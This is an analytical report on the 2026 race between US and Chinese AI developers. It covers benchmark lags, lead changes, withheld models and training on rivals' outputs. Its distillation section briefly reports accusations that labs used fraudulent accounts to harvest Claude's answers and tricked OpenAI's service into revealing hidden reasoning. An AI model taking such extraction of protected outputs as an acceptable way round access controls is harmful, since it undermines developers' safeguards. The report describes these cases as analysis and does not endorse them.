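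The lag on the ECI also depends on how near-ties are treated. Under the 5% rule from Epoch AI's May study, K3 would probably count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which held the record until 22 April, and the lag would be only 2.8 months.

The trend-line figure of 6.1 months measures the gap between China and the United States. It compares the line through China's record-setting models with the line through American ones, so K3 is only one of the points that determine it.

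### Estimates that rely on judgement

Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. K3 seemed clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three months earlier, so the lag had to be longer than that. The preliminary ECI score suggested a lag of about six months, and Mowshowitz expected K3 to do slightly worse in real use than on tests.

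This estimate also combines two stages of training. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to carry out tasks. Mowshowitz thought Moonshot was closer to the leaders in post-training, partly because it had trained on outputs from Anthropic's models. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind, based on the mathematics the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

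Other observers reached similar figures. Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to three to five months, from an earlier, debated figure of six to nine months. Dean Ball of OpenAI found K3 about as good at coding as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of roughly three and a half to six and a half months.

### How long until a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

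The longest figures in the dispute came from looking forward. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index, then extended three trend lines until they reached that level:

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% interval | Months after Mythos Preview | Months after K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November to 22 February | 8.6 | 5.3 |
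| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October to 21 April | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December to 18 June | 11.0 | 7.7 |

scaling01 reports the lags in the fourth column, which count from Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April. By the time K3 appeared, 3.3 of those months had already passed. The last column shows how long a Chinese developer still needed on 16 July, and only this column is directly comparable with K3's backward-looking lag on the same day.

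The two lags are almost equal for Moonshot because it was improving about as fast as the American frontier, which gains 14 points a year. K3 was 5.5 points below Mythos Preview on the preliminary score, and Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would need 4.8 months to gain 5.5 points, or 5.3 months if measured from its trend line, since K3 was slightly above it. Looking backward, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

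The third line gives a later date because it rises more slowly. Mowshowitz notes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend. If so, that trend rises 5.5 points in 7.7 months, or only about 8.5 points a year. That is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, because Moonshot already had China's best model. If it kept up its pace, China's best score would have to rise at least as fast. Moonshot's own line was therefore the better basis for a forecast.

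None of the intervals accounts for the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 puts between 158 and 166. At Moonshot's pace, a score of 158 would make the date 2.6 months earlier, and a score of 166 would make it 4.3 months later.

Mowshowitz made a simpler forecast, that an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened.

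### The forecasts compared with what followed

No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data came close to 161 by the end of August. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2, both below K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also released in August, was still 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's separate cyber scale.

Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The evidence that this model reached Mythos Preview's level comes from scales other than the general ECI, but three of them agree:

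- Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports a score of 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, above Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Mantell and Stewart give both of those models an ECI of 166. Even if the index flattered K3.1 Pro by the equivalent of 4 ECI points, it would still be above 161.
- In Raschka's comparison, no closed model reached K3.1 Pro's score until Fable 5.1 in September. K3.1 Pro therefore outscored Fable 5, which is close to Mythos Preview in estimated capability.
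- The UK's AI Security Institute found K3.1 Pro comparable in cyber capability to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview.

The first comparison is the weakest, because a new version of the index soon put K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader instead of 3. But taken together, the comparisons make it likely that Moonshot matched Mythos Preview within about six and a half months. That is two months before scaling01's central date for Moonshot and two weeks before the start of the 90% interval. The forecast from the Chinese trend line was off by more than four months. Mowshowitz's forecast was right, since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

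Z.ai is less likely to meet its date. Its GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, 4 points below K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report that the model may not appear until 2027.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training. Its three months' worth of improvement therefore came without new pre-training, from the stage where Mowshowitz thought Moonshot was already closest to the leaders. If Greenblatt's estimate was right, K3.1 Pro's pre-training was about 11 months behind by October. Moonshot may find it harder to repeat this gain without training a new base model.

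scaling01 had also argued in July that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. That turned out to be only partly right. Both companies released those models by the autumn, and K3.1 Pro still outscored them on the Artificial Analysis index of the time.

The leaders then moved further ahead. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview seven months earlier. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained only about 8 points in that time. If K3.1 Pro's score is between 161 and 166, it was 8 to 13 points behind Fable 5.2, whereas K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5 in July.

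Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by 8 December no Chinese model was among the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Fable 5.2. In just over a month, the top American score had risen by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1. Chinese models had also largely lost their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 cost $5.08.

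## The leader's margin over its closest rivals and the models it holds back

Claude Fable 5.2 gave Anthropic an unusually large lead, but only for about a week. On 9 November 2026 the model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly level with Fable 5.2. The frontier normally takes more than four months to rise by 5 points, so OpenAI must have already made most of that improvement when Fable 5.2 came out. Public scores cover only the models that companies have chosen to release, and companies usually have better ones in preparation.

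### How often the lead has changed hands

The sequence below comes from Epoch AI's September data and its later newsletters. The two dates in early September come from *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), which reports a test of Fable 5.1 the day after its release, and from the newsletter Latent Space, which covered GPT-6 Astra's launch.

| Company in the lead | From | Days | Record-setting models | Initial margin (points) |
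|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 | 6.6 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 2.4 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | about 3 September 2026 | 67 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 |
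| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | about 8, then a tie | Fable 5.2 | 5 |

The lead passed between companies four times in 2025 and three times in 2026. OpenAI held it about 80% of the time from January 2025 until Fable 5.2 appeared. Google took it twice and lost it within 23 days both times.

Some of these changes may not be real. Fable 5 took the record in June by 0.8 points, and its 90% interval (159 to 166) is almost the same as that of GPT-5.5 Pro (159 to 165). The September change is much more certain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the statistical method Epoch AI adopted in November gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score, is only 72%, so OpenAI may have shared the lead for part of the autumn.

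The count also depends on the version of the index. In Epoch AI's May data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks from 19 February 2026. In the September data, its score was 2 points lower and it never led, which removed two changes of leader. New results can change recent models' scores just as much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. By 23 October, their scores were 169 and 166.

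### Google, xAI and Meta

The two leaders' closest US rivals are Google, Meta and xAI (SpaceX's AI unit). All three were well behind them at the end of August 2026.

| Company | Best public model | ECI score | Points behind Fable 5 | Minimum lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 months |
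| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, slightly more than the best public model from any of these three. So in late summer, the two leaders were about as far ahead of their American rivals as they were of China.

Google closed most of its gap with GPT-6 Astra within weeks. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra's October score. Gemini 4 Argon, which partners received on 30 September and the public on 13 October, scored 166. The frontier usually takes almost eight months to rise by those 9 points. Google had been releasing only Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line, while it prepared Argon, so the September gap mostly reflected which models it had on sale.

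In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Neon, Google's November model, third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon performed similarly to Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task. Kan and colleagues also saw an impressive improvement but called the model overrated.

xAI and Meta have each been close to the lead before. Grok 4 was only 0.6 points behind the record in July 2025, but Grok 4.6 was 6.3 behind a year later. Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B had matched the best closed model in 2024, was 11.6 points behind with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. It recovered to 6 points behind with Muse Spark a year after that, then slipped a little. A company can evidently fall out of the leading group within a year, and Google's autumn suggests that one with enough resources can also return.

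### How fast each company is improving

In July, scaling01 fitted a trend line to each company's ECI scores and found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2 and OpenAI 14.3. If these rates had continued, Anthropic would soon have been far ahead.

But Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ECI score scaling01 had to estimate. That one uncertain estimate therefore accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's apparent advantage over OpenAI. The other companies' rates are just as sensitive to the choice of models. The table below shows the gain between two models divided by the time between their releases, then the same calculation with a different first or last model.

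| Company | Period | Points a year | Changed start or end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 | 16 | to Fable 5.2 | 19 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 14 | to GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 | to Gemini 4 Argon | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 to Grok 4.6 | 13 | from Grok 4 | 8 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark 1.2 | 17 | from Llama 3.1 405B | 13 |

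The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra assumes that it also scores 174. The November scores use Epoch AI's new method, but that changed the stronger models' scores by only about a point on average.

Anthropic and OpenAI have improved at about the same pace since April. Anthropic went from about 161 (Mythos Preview) to 174, and OpenAI went from 162 (GPT-5.5 Pro) to about 174. At the July rates of 25 points a year for Anthropic and 14.3 for OpenAI, Anthropic would have gained about 6 points on OpenAI in those seven months. Anthropic nearly kept up its earlier pace, but OpenAI sped up.

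Both companies have therefore been improving at roughly 22 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since late 2024. Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September, at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval. Seven months is a short period, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

Anthropic could still pull ahead for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. So far that difference hasn't produced a lasting lead in public scores.

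### Equal scores, unequal work

Two models that tie on the ECI can still differ in how useful they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

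A month earlier, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work. OpenAI's next upgrade scored about 5 points higher on the ECI but averaged the same on Epoch AI's work.

Two models can reach the same average with quite different strengths. In September, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's tasks include building interactive data tools, researching data centres and designing experiments, so mathematical ability probably matters less for them than on the ECI.

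The 17-point lead is still weak evidence that Anthropic is really ahead. The October round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the November round was the same size, the lead is less than two tasks' worth of credit. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on SemiAnalysis' GDPx, which has 206 tasks made by 14 specialised partners.

Fable 5.2's lead on other tests is also expensive. It scored 65 points on the Intelligence Index, but each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54, and it used almost four times as many tokens as the median model, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by O’Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about a twenty-sixth of the price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable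 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

### Mythos Preview and staged release

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a company using a model long before it sold one like it. As far as outsiders know, only Anthropic's staff had access to the model for 42 days from 24 February 2026. Selected partners then used it for another 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. scaling01 suspects Fable 5 was a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview.

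Public scores understated Anthropic's position while it held back Mythos Preview. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 5.8 ECI points behind, which is five months of progress at the usual pace. But if Mythos Preview's score was 161, as scaling01 estimates, the two companies were less than a point apart.

How long Mythos Preview exceeded every public model is much less certain, because its score could be anywhere from 158 to 166:

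- At 158, GPT-5.4 Pro matched it on 5 March, nine days after Anthropic's staff got access.
- At 161, GPT-5.5 Pro matched it on 23 April, after 58 days.
- At 166, no public model matched it until Fable 5.1 in September, after more than six months.

The advantage was probably larger in some fields than in general. Mythos Preview outscored GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber scale. On RiemannBench, a mathematics test, Mythos Preview scored 43% and Opus 4.8 scored 34%, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 seven weeks after it gave partners Mythos Preview.

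Fable 5's release showed only part of what Anthropic had developed. Anthropic offered another model, Mythos 5, only to approved users, and it scored 55% on RiemannBench. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5. Fable 5 was also difficult to score because its safeguards blocked answers to some questions. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8 instead.

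Artificial Analysis used the older model on about 8% of its tasks. If Fable 5 would have done 10 percentage points better on those tasks, using the older model lowered its overall score by less than 1 point. Counting every refusal as a failure could have lowered the score by up to 8 points.

Governments can also lower the frontier of released models. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, an edition of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government intervened. Until Anthropic restored both, GPT-5.5 Pro was again the best model the public could use.

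By November the two product lines had moved closer together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models as one underlying model with different safeguards, released on the same day. For general tasks, the public therefore no longer had to wait months for the model that approved partners were using.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

In autumn 2026 several companies showed that their best models were not yet on sale. Anthropic's engineers were using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, and the company says the models solved two open problems in black hole physics during that time. Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), ranked Google's Carbon first on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. Carbon scored nine points more than Argon, which Google had released to the public two weeks earlier.

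The mathematical results come from models that neither the public nor selected customers had access to. On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models.

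These results prove that stronger models exist but give little indication of how much stronger they are. A company can use far more computing time on one famous problem than any customer would, and it announces the successes without saying how many other problems the model failed to solve. A modest improvement on Fable 5.2 might have been enough to produce these results.

The cryptography findings are also weak evidence that the margin between the two companies is small. Both companies found weaknesses separately and disclosed them together, which would be surprising if one company's unreleased models were a year ahead of the other's. But the statement does not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the two findings were equally difficult.

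### Which way unreleased models bias the estimates

Unreleased models make the measured lag too short whenever leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. If each company's delay is the time between finishing a model and the date that analysts count as its release, then

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose a follower releases a model five months after the leader released an equally capable one. If the leader had held its model back for three and a half months before releasing it, and the follower had held its own back for one, the true lag is seven and a half months. The five-month gap between releases equals the true lag only if both developers held their models back for the same length of time.

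Followers also have unreleased models. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 before it published any weights, and all developers need time for testing. But followers' delays are probably shorter on average. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by US companies could add about a month to the true lag. Leaders also have more to lose by releasing a model early, because rivals can study it and train on its outputs, while a follower needs to publish a new model before the next frontier release makes it seem outdated.

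Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how large the correction can be. The company presented the model on 23 October, by which time it had probably caught up with Mythos Preview. The lag depends on when Mythos Preview counts as having arrived:

| Start of the count | Lag to 23 October |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 released to the public, 9 June | 4.5 months |
| Mythos Preview given to partners, 7 April | 6.5 months |
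| Mythos Preview in use by Anthropic's staff, 24 February | 7.9 months |

Moonshot's delay in releasing K3.1 Pro reduces the last figure. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so Moonshot is unlikely to have had it for much longer than the 99 days since it presented K3. Subtracting all 99 days would cut the lag to 4.7 months, but that would leave no time for the extra training. The true lag seems more likely to be six to seven and a half months, about two to three months longer than the public releases suggest.

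Among the leaders, the bias can go either way, because a comparison of public models tends to favor whichever company has released one most recently. It made Anthropic look five months behind OpenAI in April, and it probably made Google look further behind in September than it was.

The correction matters for judging who is ahead in developing AI, but not for customers choosing between products, because they can't buy unreleased models.

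### Is the bias growing?

scaling01 argued in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their most capable models because the legal position on releasing models with dangerous cyber or weapons-related capabilities was uncertain. The government's intervention over Fable 5 supports this, and so does the cryptography announcement. As models become more dangerous, companies and governments will have more reasons to delay them. A company whose internal model speeds up its own research also has less need to sell it at once.

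On the other hand, companies held models back when the risks were much smaller:

| Model | Start of the wait | Public release | Wait | Usual frontier gain in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training ended, August 2022 | March 2023 | 218 days | 3.6 points |
| o3 | results announced, December 2024 | April 2025 | 117 days | 4.5 points |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | staff access, February 2026 | June 2026 | 105 days | 4.0 points |

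The last column uses Epoch AI's rates of 6 points a year for the period of GPT-4 and 14 for the other two. By this measure, the wait for Mythos Preview corresponded to about as much hidden progress as the wait for GPT-4, although it was half as long.

The starting points in the table differ, and OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably finished training o3 and Mythos Preview some time before the dates shown. The three cases are also conspicuous ones. Argon reached the public only 13 days after it reached partners, and OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra to paying users within days of giving it to selected organisations.

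Competition limits how long a company can hold back a model. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public without falling far behind in sales only while its rivals had nothing much better to offer. By late April, OpenAI was selling a model with about the same general capability as Mythos Preview. With three companies near the top, a model that one of them withholds for half a year is likely to be out of date by the time it is released.

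A constant wait makes each estimate of the lag too short by a similar amount, so it has little effect on whether the lag appears to grow or shrink. The evidence so far suggests that the wait in days has stayed the same or shortened. Its effect in points may still be growing, because progress has sped up. At the 22 points a year that Anthropic and OpenAI have gained since April, a wait of 105 days would hide about 6 points of progress instead of 4.

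Outsiders know when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview only because the company published the date. If developers regularly disclosed when each new model entered internal use, even months afterwards, analysts could directly measure the time between internal use and release.

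## How followers copy: replication and training on rivals' outputs

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while spending far less on compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, considers three ways to make up for a tenfold compute gap: inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models.

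Ho asks whether each of these helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method lets everyone train an equally good model with half the compute, a leader with ten times the follower's compute keeps that advantage. A follower narrows the gap only through savings that the leader doesn't share. Ho thinks training on a rival's outputs is the only one of the three that clearly helps the follower more, and that it probably reduces the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold.

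### Inventing better methods

Developers who are short of compute have a reason to use it more efficiently. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute. Ho adds that small developers can take more risks because their failed training runs cost less, although a failed run may use up just as large a share of their budget.

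Ho still expects the leaders to innovate faster. Testing an idea properly takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for local prices. OpenAI and Google, rather than any company with little compute, developed modern Transformer language models and reasoning models.

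### Why it helps to know that something works

A developer that reproduces a known method can skip many of the failed experiments behind it. Methods spread as researchers publish papers, talk to each other and change employers. Even a product announcement helps, because it shows that the problem can be solved. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon broke once one person had done it.

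Knowing that a rival has succeeded can save a follower months of testing. Suppose a developer has ten ideas, each of which takes a month to test, and thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them works. Testing them in turn until one succeeds takes 9.1 months on average and usually ends in failure, so the developer should expect to spend over 45 months per success. If a rival then shows that one of the ten does work, the average search falls to 5.5 months. If the rival's product also narrows the choice to two ideas, it falls to 1.5 months.

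AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented case of replication. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. By Ho's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. On proteins from a 2020 competition, it scored 80.3%, about twice as far from a perfect score as AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Knowing the broad design was apparently not enough to reproduce the whole advance.

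Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several other companies had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but didn't match o1 on SemiAnalysis' tests until May. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher, but Ho calls that figure a speculative guess.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning behind its correct answers more likely. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that DeepSeek also trained a version this way from a plain pre-trained model, with no copied reasoning to start from. That version was less efficient and slightly erratic, but it is good evidence that DeepSeek could reproduce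 o1's main advance without o1's outputs.

The released R1 may still have benefited from training on rivals' outputs. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing hidden reasoning.

### The leaders copy too

Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, one of OpenAI's closest rivals benefited from the announcement sooner than DeepSeek did. Leaders can also study what followers publish, especially when the weights are open, and researchers move between companies in both directions.

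Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. Z.ai and MiniMax, both followers, still spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that these runs took up 12.3% of the total at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share suggests that followers do save on experiments, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

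A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model. Ho assumes this takes three months, during which the frontier usually rises by about 3.5 ECI points.

In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discuss whether Chinese developers get more capability from each dollar. Lambert increasingly thinks they do but can't say why. A Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to aim at catching up instead of pushing the frontier, which would make sense if knowing the leader's direction saves a lot of searching.

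### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to the next word. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90%, Sydney at 8% and Melbourne at 2%. If q is the student's probability for each word, training minimises

−(0.90 log q(Canberra) + 0.08 log q(Sydney) + 0.02 log q(Melbourne)).

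A student model that sees only the teacher's written answer, "Canberra", minimises −log q(Canberra), where q is the student's probability for that answer. It learns the right answer but not the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives, so it learns less from each example.

Rivals of the closed developers mostly have to work with the models' written answers, without the probabilities the models assigned to each possible next token. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main service has never provided these probabilities, that Google stopped providing them for models after Gemini 2.5, and that xAI's service accepts requests for them but returns nothing. So what people now call distillation is usually ordinary training on another model's text.

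*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for a rival's model: writing new training examples, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning existing data and grading the attempts of the model being trained. The reasoning is especially valuable, which is one reason many US developers hide their models' reasoning.

### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek tested distillation from its own model, R1, by training smaller Qwen models on 800,000 examples prepared with it. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a test of expert-level science.

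| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores 44 points lower than the largest on AIME but only 10 points lower on MATH. An easy test can therefore make a small student look almost as good as its teacher. Ho estimates that a model trained without distillation would need several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH.

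Savings across a broad range of skills matter more for the lag, and the evidence for them is thin. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do much worse on tests of factual recall. Ho tentatively infers a several-fold saving from this evidence. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to an effective gap of 2.5.

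Training on rivals' reasoning can help much more on some tests than on others. In a controlled experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning from small and mid-range models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. On the harder MATH test, the reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning how to set out an answer, because the untrained model's score of below 1% is implausibly low for its mathematical ability.

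### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It said it had traced the accounts through technical data and, in Moonshot's case, matched them to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* includes that accusation in its totals.

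The last column below applies Interconnects' assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
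| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agent work, software engineering | 288–720 billion |

Ho estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, while CNAS estimates 6.4 billion. MiniMax and Alibaba would therefore have had far more tokens than they needed for a serious training effort. Interconnects expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4 model.

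However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefited. MiniMax made almost four times as many as Moonshot, yet Moonshot had the stronger models for most of 2026. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek made the fewest of the three companies Anthropic named in February and is still among China's strongest developers. But these counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models, and the companies may have used other developers' models more.

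On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim and named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development and say it significantly shortens their timelines, but they don't say by how much.

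It is doubtful that Fable 5 contributed much to K3, because Anthropic released it only 37 days before Moonshot presented K3 and withdrew it for part of that time. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot may well have collected those outputs, as the agencies say, but not had time to gain much from them. But it had over four months before it presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving K3 more post-training, the stage where such data is most useful.

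The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 had been available since January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so they could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Responding to the July accusation, China's Commerce Ministry said that the US claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

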